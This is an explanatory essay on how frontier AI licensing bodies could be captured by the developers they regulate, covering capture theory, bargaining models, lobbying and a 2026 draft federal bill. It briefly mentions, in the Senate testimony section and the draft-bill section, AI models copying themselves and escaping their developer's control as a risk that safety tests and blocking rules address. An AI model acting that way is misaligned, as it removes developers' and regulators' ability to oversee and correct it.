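# Protecting AI regulators from capture by the developers they license

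## What is regulatory capture, and what would an AI licensing body do?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry repeatedly or lastingly steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. Economists and political scientists developed the idea mainly by studying American agencies, such as those that oversaw railways, broadcasting and airlines. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because, since 2023, legislators, researchers and some AI companies have proposed that a public body should license the most capable general-purpose models. Only a handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train such models, and they understand their products far better than any official does.

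In one decision that a licensing body would face, a developer applies to release a model it has finished training. Officials must judge whether the model could, for example, help a non-expert make a biological weapon. The developer designed and ran the tests, and its engineers are best able to explain the results. Fees from this company and a few others may also fund the agency. The officials find nothing alarming in the file and approve the release. They may well be right, but an outsider would struggle to tell a sound approval from one that the developer had in effect written for itself.

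### What a licence covers

Under licensing, an activity is illegal until a public body, or one acting under its authority, permits it, and that body can later withdraw permission. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) contrasts this with ordinary enforcement, which penalises a company after it breaks a rule. Governments already require such permission for air travel, power generation, drug manufacture and banking.

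An AI law could license the developer as an organisation, much as a bank needs authorisation to operate. It could instead license a training run, the months-long computation that produces a model, or the model's release. A release licence is the closest to familiar practice, since a drug company may sell a medicine only after testing. Anderljung and colleagues doubt that a release licence would be enough for models capable of large-scale harm. Thieves can steal a model before release, or staff can leak it. Developers also use models internally and try them out on small groups first, and some models may never be meant for the public. A licence to develop could therefore require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before training begins. Other fields already have controls at this stage. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate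 before anyone may test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the federal government and submit to inspection.

Some later proposals would license auditors instead of developers. The government would authorise private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. Both the auditors and the agency that licenses them could then be captured.

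Whatever the law licenses, the agency needs powers beyond granting licences. It must be able to demand documents, inspect premises, order audits, require prompt reports of serious accidents, and suspend or revoke licences. It also needs lesser penalties, such as fines and public naming, because an agency whose only sanction is to shut down a major company will rarely use it. All of these powers depend on information, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, and the developer holds most of it. In 2023 they described the tests for dangerous capabilities as largely qualitative and made to order for each model. Such tests leave much to judgement, so whoever conducts them has considerable room to influence the results.

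### The proposals of 2023

The idea reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported that he proposed a US or global agency to license the most powerful systems. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, the agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as tests of whether they can copy themselves and escape their developer's control. Independent experts, separate from both the company and the agency, would audit compliance. Altman said he wanted licensing for the much more powerful systems he expected, not for the models of that time.

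Gary Marcus, another witness and an AI researcher critical of the industry, wanted a safety review before any mass release, like the US Food and Drug Administration's, and a monitoring agency with authority to recall products. Christina Montgomery of IBM, the third witness, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI and at first told the senators that no new agency was needed. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not remember large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

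George Stigler, the Chicago economist whose 1971 essay shaped the theory of regulatory capture, held that industries as a rule acquire regulation for their own benefit. On that view, a company that asks for a licence is asking for protection. Altman's Senate testimony alone isn't enough to tell whether OpenAI was doing so. He told the senators that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that start-ups and open-source projects should be spared. A company seeking protection would be expected to ask for the opposite, although it is much easier to propose such a burden in a speech than to accept it as a rule.

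*Frontier AI Regulation*, published the same year, was the fullest early treatment of the idea. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, all likely licensees. The paper argues that licensing is warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. It also warns that its own proposal could lead to capture. An agency without enough expertise may come to depend on the companies' knowledge, and regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the agency has that expertise. The paper's suggested remedies include a waiting period before officials may join the companies they oversaw and regular reassessment of the rules.

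In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and the senior Republican of the subcommittee that had heard Altman, proposed a legislative framework. In the text from Blumenthal's office, an independent oversight body would register companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules, expressly to limit capture.

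Hawley put his name to the framework even though he had said at the May hearing that federal agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He had suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead. The framework included both the right to sue and an oversight body, but it did not provide for anyone to examine that body.

### A test for capture

People use the word capture loosely, often for any decision that pleases a company. The most careful definition comes from Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a collection of studies that mostly concern American agencies. Anyone who alleges capture, they argue, should be able to do the following:

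1. State what the public interest requires, in a form that others can dispute and show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry acted, and meant, to bring the move about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

These requirements can be applied to the approval described earlier. The public interest might be that no company releases a model that makes a biological weapon significantly easier to build than it would be without the model. That meets the first requirement because an opponent could call it too strict or too lax. A shift would show up over a series of decisions, for example if officials raised the permitted level of risk each time a new model came close to it. One generous approval would not be enough, because the shift must be consistent or repeated. Evidence for the third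 part might be a record of the developer pressing for the higher limit, knowing what it would do to safety, and of officials giving way.

Most accusations of capture fail on the third part. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to become US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older such a commission became, the more it would incline to the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the Commission, but it proves only that one interested observer expected them to. Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline market, the nearest thing to a complete demonstration of capture, but even there they find the industry's part hard to prove.

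Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring intent will leave some real capture undetected. This may be a serious drawback where influence works through shared assumptions and officials come to think like the companies without noticing. Carpenter and Moss count such a change of outlook as capture only if companies deliberately set out to produce it. Their standard is sensible for judging an agency with a record, but legislators designing a new agency have no record to examine and need not wait for proof of intent. They can justify a safeguard by showing that companies have the motive and opportunity to capture the regulator, though this would not be enough to conclude that a regulator has been captured.

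### How much capture is too much

The degree of capture matters for whether to license AI at all. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation. They call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with the policy and the agency replaced entirely. Both definitions depend on the effect on the public, regardless of officials' motives. In an example with invented figures, a licensing system free of capture would give the public a net benefit of 100. Capture is weak if industry influence cuts that benefit to 40, and strong if it leaves the public 20 worse off than with no system.

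Hardly anyone denies that companies will have some influence over a licensing body. Those who oppose licensing because of capture therefore need to show that strong capture is likely, or so harmful that even a modest chance of it outweighs the benefits. Stigler and his followers thought something close to strong capture was normal in regulation. In the closing chapter of the same volume, Moss and Carpenter disagree. They suspect that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, suffer weak capture and that strong capture is probably far less common, though they give no measured rate. Experience from other industries also may not carry over to AI. Altman told the Senate that the number of companies able to train true frontier models would stay small because of the resources required, and a regulator that deals with so few companies has few rival sources of expertise to weigh against theirs.

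Weak capture is also a concern. If the risk is a catastrophe, the lost 60 in the example could be most of what the public wanted from the agency. A contributor to ProMarket makes the general point that officials need to guard against industry influence even when it falls far short of justifying an end to regulation, and adds that capture is hard to measure.

### What resembles capture

Regulators also fail for reasons other than capture, and those failures need different remedies. In the example, officials might make an honest mistake and approve a dangerous model because nobody, inside or outside the company, yet knew how to elicit the dangerous behaviour. The developer would benefit from the error without having caused it, and the remedy would be better testing. Carpenter and Moss stress that a benefit to industry isn't always a sign of capture, since it may result from coincidence, error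 or a rule that serves the public well.

An agency may also have too little funding to do its job. Blumenthal told the witnesses in May 2023 that Congress could create ten new agencies and, without money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around 'em". Underfunding counts as capture only if the industry worked to keep the agency underfunded. But it can lead to capture, because officials who cannot run a test themselves must rely on someone who can.

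Political interference is harder to distinguish from capture. A president might order the agency to approve a model for fear that China will otherwise take the lead. If the president reached that view independently, the agency has lost its independence to a politician rather than a company. If the developers supplied the argument and lobbied for the order, this may count as capture through an elected official. Carpenter and Moss accept that legislators can be captured as well as agencies, but they think a loosening of rules is less likely to meet their definition if voters have endorsed it in repeated elections.

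Consultation is the easiest to confuse with capture because the two can look identical from outside. A regulator that never spoke to developers would write bad rules. At the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed. Altman said that he loved his current job, and when Kennedy asked who else might qualify, he offered to send recommendations. Such an offer is ordinary in a field with few experts, and a senator gives up nothing by accepting a list of names. It would look more like capture if an agency hired only from the list and then began to relax its standards. It helps if officials also hear from the companies' critics and competitors, and if they publish what each party asked for so that others can compare the requests with the final rule.

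### Lax rules and closed markets

Capture can push regulation in opposite directions. Carpenter and Moss use the term corrosive capture for cases in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. An AI agency captured in this way might accept each developer's own definition of a dangerous capability, or rarely use its power to audit. Licences would remain in force and reassure the public while the agency did less and less to check the developers holding them.

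Entry-barrier capture, the older concern of Stigler and his contemporaries, works through rules that burden newcomers more than established companies. An AI agency might require every applicant, even those whose models pose little danger, to maintain a large compliance department and a security operation that only the richest developers can afford. This would keep rivals out and prices high, and the established companies could describe the requirements as safety measures.

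Carpenter and Moss observe that most complaints of recent decades concern the corrosive form. They explain that companies can easily agree to ask for lighter rules, which save all of them money, whereas a barrier to entry helps some companies and hurts others. This explanation may fit frontier AI less well, because the few leading developers could all gain from a barrier against everyone else. The two forms can also occur together. Marcus warned the Senate about regulation that resembles "greenwashing", in which nothing much happens to the big companies while the paperwork keeps out the small ones.

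Neither the strictness of a rule nor its cost therefore proves whether a regulator has been captured. Carpenter and Moss give the example of American limits on cotton dust in textile mills. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed in 1992 that large companies had stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had paid to comply, and he inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. He may have been right, but the rule might also have survived through inertia or because the public supported it.

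An expensive AI safety test would be ambiguous in the same way. A remedy for one form of capture can also encourage the other. Anderljung and colleagues suggest public subsidies to help smaller developers meet the cost of a licence. Exempting those developers would be cheaper, but Altman conceded at the hearing that a smaller model can still cause great harm, and large companies could use the exemption to argue for lighter treatment themselves.

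## How does an industry come to control its regulator?

The economic theory of capture starts from the fact that each company has far more at stake in a rule than each member of the public. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lax safety rule saves each of five AI developers $100 million a year and costs each of 250 million adults $4 a year in added risk. The public loses $1 billion and the companies gain $500 million, so the rule does more harm than good. Yet each company has good reason to pay lawyers and lobbyists to defend it. Most adults will never hear of the rule, and hardly any would spend an afternoon opposing it to save $4.

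### Why a few companies outweigh the public

*The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) traces this imbalance to the way democracies make decisions. A traveller choosing between a train and a plane has reason to compare them, because she will get the one she picks. But a voter decides rarely, on hundreds of questions at once, and with almost no chance of changing the result, so studying any one of them isn't worth his time. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries will therefore face ten determined efforts to elect somebody more obliging, and cannot count on support from a public that hardly noticed. In return for favours, industries give the parties votes and resources such as campaign money.

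Companies have to organise too, and each would rather the others paid for the lobbying. According to a ProMarket article (2021), Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that small groups of producers overcome this problem best. Each member of a small group has more at stake and so more reason to contribute. Stigler called it only a plausible conjecture that concentrated industries can put more into a campaign for legislation. If he was right, frontier AI is close to the ideal case for organised lobbying, because it has only a handful of developers.

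Stigler also explained why an industry might prefer a licence to a subsidy. American limits on oil imports cost consumers about $5 billion a year. He reckoned the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive, but refiners would have had to share the cash with every newcomer it drew in. He proposed a general rule that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry to its market. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. An AI licence also controls entry, so his argument applies directly to proposals for one.

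Organised opponents can delay the regulation an industry wants. Of the occupations Stigler studied, only veterinarians served one well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers. States with more livestock relative to their rural population began licensing veterinarians later. With AI, the organised customers would be the businesses that pay to use the models. They might well fight a licence that raised prices, but they have less reason to fight lax safety checks, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

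In 1976 Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, proposed a broader theory in which officials weigh competing interests and do not always side with business. An official who wants support from several groups will usually give an industry only part of what it asks for. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman still defends Stigler's main insights, but in less absolute terms. He points out that rules that benefit health or safety can still hurt competition. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones can, and many smaller American banks left the market after the financial reforms of 2010.

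### A finding that officials can hide

Stigler wrote mainly about politicians and parties. An agency's officials answer to a legislature, which can cut their budget, hold embarrassing inquiries or abolish the agency. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a 1988 working paper published in a journal in 1991, Laffont and Tirole asked how officials could still favour a company. They argued that officials can do this because they know things the legislature does not.

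The model has three parties: a legislature, an agency and a company with no competitors. The company knows whether its costs are low or high, but the legislature sees only the final bill. A company with low costs can therefore pretend to have high ones, make less effort and keep the benefit, which economists call a rent. The legislature lacks the time and expertise to check, so it relies on the agency. The agency sometimes discovers the company's true costs and otherwise learns nothing.

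An agency that discovers a company's true costs can prove them to the legislature. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it has and claim that it found nothing. A company with high costs has no rent to protect, so it does not care what the agency reports. The risk of capture arises only when the agency learns that costs are low. A truthful report would then eliminate the company's rent, which gives the company a motive to reward the agency for staying silent.

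Outright bribes are rare, but Laffont and Tirole list subtler favours. Officials may hope for a job with the company or its law firm, and friendships may incline them to treat it kindly. The company can also refrain from criticising the agency in public, or help elected politicians who have influence over it. Bribes and favours are both inefficient ways to benefit an official. A bribe risks prosecution, an expensive dinner is worth less to the guest than its price, and most officials feel some discomfort at betraying the public. In the model, the company must therefore spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency one dollar's worth of benefit, where λ is the amount wasted.

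Collusion does not pay if

(1 + λ) × (s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ

s₁ is the agency's income when it reports the finding, s₀ is its income when it claims to have found nothing, and Φ is what the company gains from silence. The left side is what the company would have to spend to compensate the agency for the reward it loses by staying quiet. If this is at least Φ, the company has no profitable offer to make. The legislature's best policy makes the two sides equal, since any larger reward would waste public money.

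Laffont and Tirole wrote about costs, but the same reasoning applies to a safety finding. Suppose officials discover that a new AI model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. Hiding the result would let the developer release the model months earlier, which is worth $200 million to it. Suppose also that only a tenth of what the developer spends on influence reaches the officials as something they value, such as a future job. The developer must then spend $10 to deliver $1, so λ is 9. If it spent all $200 million, the officials would receive benefits worth $20 million. Reporting the danger must therefore be worth at least $20 million more to them than hiding it.

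No civil service pays bonuses on that scale, yet many officials report what they find. One explanation is that much less than a tenth gets through, because honest officials place little value on a favour that comes with a condition. Another is that the reward need not be money. Promotion, professional reputation and a bigger agency budget all count towards the difference between s₁ and s₀. So does punishment for concealment, though only in proportion to the chance of discovery. An official with a one-in-four chance of losing a career worth $4 million has an expected loss of $1 million, well short of $20 million.

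### Ways to make collusion unprofitable

Each term in the condition suggests a remedy. The legislature can raise the reward for reporting. Stigler ended his essay with similar advice, saying that getting a different kind of commissioner requires changing the agency's political support and ending rewards for commissioners who serve the industry. But the model assumes that the legislature can verify a finding, and tests for dangerous AI capabilities have often depended on judgement. If officials earned more by reporting danger, some would see danger in ambiguous results, and the legislature could not easily detect this. A reward would be safer if it applied only to findings that another team could reproduce.

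Rules can also make favours more expensive to deliver. If a ban on later employment with developers halved the share that reached officials, from a tenth to a twentieth, the reward in the example could fall to $10 million. Laffont and Tirole caution that such bans have a drawback where few people have the necessary expertise. An engineer who would have to leave the field after working in government may never join the agency. Economists have since tried to measure how much the prospect of an industry job sways officials.

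Laffont and Tirole put most weight on reducing what the company stands to gain from capture. In their model, the legislature reimburses more of the company's actual costs, so that a company with low costs gains less by hiding them. The company then has less reason to economise, and customers pay higher prices, even if no official ever accepts a favour. Laffont and Tirole therefore think that visible attempts at capture are probably only the "tip of the iceberg", and that the larger part consists of the rules meant to prevent them.

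An AI agency could reduce the developer's stake in hiding a finding by attaching smaller consequences to each one. If a bad test result led to a limited release and a repair instead of blocking the model for months, hiding it might be worth $50 million to the developer, and the necessary reward would fall to $5 million. This would be a bad approach if the limited release were itself dangerous.

The remaining remedy is to give officials less discretion, which in the model means making the outcome depend less on what the agency reports. A statute might forbid the release of any model that fails a published test, whatever officials think of the result, so that they have fewer favors to offer developers. But a fixed test soon goes out of date, and developers can train their models to pass it. A companion paper by Laffont and Tirole (1988), subtitled *Regulatory Institutions*, examines why a legislature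 that mistrusts a regulator might deny it certain powers. It also considers hearings at which advocacy groups can challenge a proposed rule. How well broader powers for the regulator work depends partly on how effective those groups are as watchdogs.

Laffont and Tirole found that opposing interest groups do not necessarily cancel each other out. In one version of their model, environmentalists want a polluting company to produce less. They gain if the agency hides a finding that costs are high, because the legislature has a high-cost company produce less when it is unsure of the costs than when it knows them. The company gains if the agency hides a finding that costs are low. Both therefore want the legislature uninformed, and their pressures on the agency add up. More generally, an interest group has most power over an agency when it wants information hidden, because hiding information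 is what the agency can do. People worried about a dangerous AI model want the finding published. They can act as watchdogs, but in this model only the developer gains from getting the agency to hide the finding.

Laffont and Tirole treat the legislature as devoted to the public good, but admit that this is "clearly an oversimplification", because interest groups influence legislators as well. If a developer can persuade the legislature directly, paying officials to report dangers will not help much. Laffont and Tirole also treat the agency's chance of discovering the truth as fixed by its investigation budget, though in practice a company can influence that chance.

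### Control without a bargain

When the agency discovers nothing, the company keeps its rent and does not owe any official a favour. In the example, suppose officials have an 80 per cent chance of discovering the danger and would always report it. The developer can then expect to keep a fifth of the $200 million, or $40 million. If it can reduce the chance of discovery to 30 per cent, it can expect to keep $140 million, a gain of $100 million, even though every official behaves honestly.

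An industry can gain control of its regulator by overwhelming it with information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, blames the American rules for making regulations. Congress and the courts never required anyone to filter what goes into the process, and the incentives encourage participants to submit too much. An agency generally has to answer significant comments on a proposed rule, and a company that leaves out an objection may be unable to raise it in court later, so its lawyers include everything. In a later version of the article, Wagner (2011) observes that courts developed some of these doctrines to make agency decisions more open, but the doctrines have often made the decisions so complicated that only the best-informed insiders can follow them.

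An AI developer could overwhelm a licensing body by answering a request for test results with a million pages of logs, and nobody could accuse the developer of withholding anything. A public-interest group with two technical staff would give up on reading them long before the agency did. More disclosure would make the problem worse unless the agency could require a short summary, with a named person responsible for its accuracy, and refuse applications that buried the important results.

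Officials may also come to see things as the industry does, which lawyers and economists call cultural or cognitive capture. Engstrom (2013) contrasts older theories of capture, which rest on material interests, with newer ones that describe a "creeping colonization of ideas". James Kwak, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's edited volume, explains cultural capture through identity, status and relationships. Kwak argues that officials give more credit to people they see as part of their own group, people they look up to, and people they know and will meet again.

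All of these influences could be strong in AI. An official who trained as a machine-learning researcher may think of the developer's engineers as colleagues and of outside critics as amateurs. The engineers may be old classmates, earn many times his salary, and have published the papers from which he learned the subject. If he accepts the developer's view that a risk is speculative, he may do so sincerely, without having received any favour. The remedies from the bargaining model would do little here. A reward for reporting alarming results would not lead him to report a result he does not find alarming, and a ban on later employment would not make him admire the engineers less.

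Regulators who sincerely agree with the industry's engineers are also hard to fault, because the engineers may be right. An agency can still make sure that its staff regularly hear capable people argue the other side, and it can recruit from universities and other safety-critical industries as well as from AI companies. These measures would not remove shared assumptions, but they would make it more likely that someone questions them.

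An industry can also come to control a regulator that depends on a developer's expertise to run tests or interpret their output, even if officials remain suspicious. The legal scholar Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the detailed, fast-changing knowledge that good rules for AI would need. Drawing on Stigler and Olson, he expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He concludes that governments should rarely write laws for a particular technology and should instead rely on general law, such as the right to sue for harm, which judges adapt case by case.

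His argument is strong against an agency with few experts of its own. It is weaker as an argument for relying on courts, because judges know even less about AI than a specialist agency would. A lawsuit does have the advantage that each side hires its own experts and challenges the other's. But it normally comes after the injury, and compensation is of limited use after a catastrophe that no company could pay for.

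### How good is the evidence?

Stigler's essay became the standard reference for capture even though it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. His evidence was mixed. He studied the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to the roads. Limits tended to be stricter in states where railway journeys were short, few farmers owned trucks and roads were poor. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

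The pattern fits the theory, but a state might also restrict heavy trucks on bad roads to protect the roads. The cargo limits in Texas and Louisiana are stronger evidence. Both states allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Serving a second station doesn't make a truck do more damage to a road, so it is hard to see what public purpose the difference served.

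In his other test, Stigler examined when states began to license eleven occupations, from lawyers to barbers. He expected larger and more urban occupations to be licensed earlier. More than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he wrote that the results were "not robust". A contributor to ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the essay's weaknesses. Deregulation soon cast doubt on the theory as well. Stigler had used airlines and trucking as examples of industries that benefited from control of entry, but Congress opened the airline market to competition in 1978 and loosened its control of trucking in 1980.

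Later scholars have extended the complaint to the whole field. Most claims of capture are made without a serious attempt to establish cause, as Wallach stresses in a review of Carpenter and Moss's volume. Moss and Carpenter write that the older and more extreme diagnoses no longer have compelling evidence behind them.

The bargaining model helps to explain why proof of capture is so scarce. Researchers can find little evidence when officials successfully hide a finding, and none when a safeguard stops them from hiding it. A change in the terms of the bargain could provide better evidence. If a legislature banned officials from taking industry jobs, and reports of unsafe products then rose although the products had not changed, officials had probably been withholding findings before the ban. To detect cultural capture, researchers could compare how officials with and without an industry background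 decide similar cases, ideally in an agency that assigns cases at random.

Carpenter and Moss also require proof of the industry's intent, which would have to come from elsewhere. A developer may submit a large volume of documents as a deliberate tactic or because its lawyers are cautious. An AI regulator would also make few decisions about few companies, so statistical comparisons might reveal little for years. Investigators would have to rely on the original test results, successive drafts of the decision, and whatever the developer wrote to officials while they were drafting it.

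## How much influence do AI developers already have over their overseers?

Congress has not yet created an agency to license frontier models, so developers have no licensing decisions to influence. But they already have ample access to the legislators who would write such an agency's rules, the officials who ask the public for advice on AI, and the outside organisations that test models. It is harder to establish how much that access has changed policy.

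### What policy experts reported in 2024

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The experts, mostly in the United States, included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and think-tank researchers. One interview was with a group, so more than 17 people took part. The researchers did not approach anyone who was working at the time for a company developing general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways in which industries influence policy, asked which mattered most in AI, and then asked for examples.

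| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, briefings and other lobbying |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping research through funding, computing power and jobs |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models, or releasing them selectively |
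| Status | 7 | Winning deference through technical or social prestige |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing coverage through sponsorship and relationships |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money, or favours such as speaking invitations |
| Information overload | 1 | Submitting more than officials can assess |

Companies can set the agenda before anyone drafts a rule. One expert described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make America lose an AI race with China. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over technical details, where they know far more than the legislator. The staffer compared this to arguing with the military over a strategy using the military's own statistics.

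A company's voluntary rules can also shape legislation. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy describing the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. Some experts feared that legislators would treat such policies as the starting point for law. The former staffer suggested that large companies may want a law that requires what they already do, since it costs them little and forces competitors to catch up. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law on frontier AI safety, it also noted that leading developers already had similar practices, but argued that without a legal requirement, competition could tempt them to cut back. Both accounts may be right, because a law can prevent companies from weakening their safeguards and still spare the leading ones a stricter standard.

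Only one expert mentioned the information overload that Wagner describes, and none suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry, as Kwak says financial regulators did with banks. But both kinds of influence mainly affect officials who work on one industry's files for years, and no such officials existed for general-purpose AI. An agency that began to process licence applications could soon experience both.

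Most of the experts worried about weak rules or none, which is the corrosive form of capture. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered. One recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum, though it might have got the second seat anyway. Companies have also helped pay for technically trained staff in Congress. The former staffer thought that such expertise makes the most extreme regulation less likely, which could reflect industry influence or better-informed lawmaking.

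The table shows how many interviews included an expert calling each channel important. It does not measure how far any channel changed policy, and the table that the interviewer showed the experts may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues found some of their experts through personal referrals, and they warn that the sample may not be representative as a result. Their definition of capture is looser than Carpenter and Moss's because it does not require intent. Even so, most experts did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured. The experts also named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews and no other goal came up in more than seven, so even these experts might struggle to agree on the public interest that a captured policy would depart from.

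### What companies write to agencies

American agencies generally have to invite written comments before they issue a rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used these comments to look for signs of what Wagner calls information capture. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and kept 2,664 after removing mass mailings, comments shorter than two pages and some other files. They used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its accuracy against comments they had annotated by hand.

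Companies' comments contained less evidence than those of any other kind of organisation, and only private individuals cited less. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited between nine and ten. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. This suggests that companies may not have been using their knowledge to dominate the process, since their comments might then be expected to contain the most evidence.

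Businesses were also no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. Just 38 of the 779 commenters, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, accounted for 55 per cent of these self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of the citations were to papers that had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations.

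Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. The result is useful but limited. Wagner's complaint is about the volume of information, but the study's main comparisons hold comment length constant, which removes much of the effect she describes. The study also excludes supplementary attachments. Its classification may count a company's technical report as a website, so some evidence that looks informal could be detailed and hard for officials to check. The 709 business comments came from companies of every sort, so the averages are weak evidence about the few that train frontier models.

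The study also cannot show whether any comment changed a rule, partly because many of the 40 proposals have not led to regulation. Evidence from other fields suggests that an agency's reply to a comment is not a reliable sign that the comment changed the rule. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court. Companies can also make their arguments in private meetings or congressional testimony, where no one expects a citation.

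### Lobbying and campaign money

Lobbying on AI grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT. According to figures Wei and colleagues cite from the advocacy group Public Citizen, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them. That year, 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry, though we can't tell from this count whether the meetings led to any concessions.

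Election spending has since become a second means of influence. In February 2026 Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* reported that Leading the Future, a political committee backed by billionaires, planned to spend $125 million that year to elect members of Congress who favour lighter regulation. Anthropic's $20 million went to Public First, a group that supports candidates who want safety rules. The first sum is a group's whole budget and the second is a single donation, so they are not directly comparable. Meta put $65 million into politics ahead of the midterm elections but later took back $25 million, according to a reporter's post quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

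The industry has lost some important fights despite these resources. Technology companies have sought federal preemption, a national law that would override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. It also reports that Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked him to veto it. The association has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, based on its own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

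Democrats, who have mostly resisted preemption, then won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Attentive voters, whom Stigler expected to be few, are a real obstacle to capture, at least while their interest lasts. But they are more likely to notice a national election or a ban on state laws than the wording of a clause about who may audit a model.

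Developers also do not always want the same rules. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported the AI safety language in a state bill while OpenAI objected to it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Stigler's argument that a small industry can organise easily assumes that its members agree on what to ask for. When they disagree, legislators can hear one company's experts contradict another's. This would help legislators less if the companies disagreed only about how light the rules should be.

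### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. It followed Anthropic's (2026) *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals published in June. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* summarised the terms. Developers would have to adopt safety frameworks, report on new models, protect whistleblowers and notify the Commerce Department of serious incidents. Independent evaluators registered with the department would periodically assess the developers and their models. A developer could pay its evaluator directly, provided the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

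The government could block an AI model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model. The law would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

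The draft was weaker than the framework in several places:

| Subject | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Published standards, and possibly a licence | Evaluators certify themselves and register |
| Who pays | Government money or a common industry fund, to keep evaluators independent | Developers may pay directly |
| Who chooses | Government could rate evaluators and assign the best at random | Developers choose |
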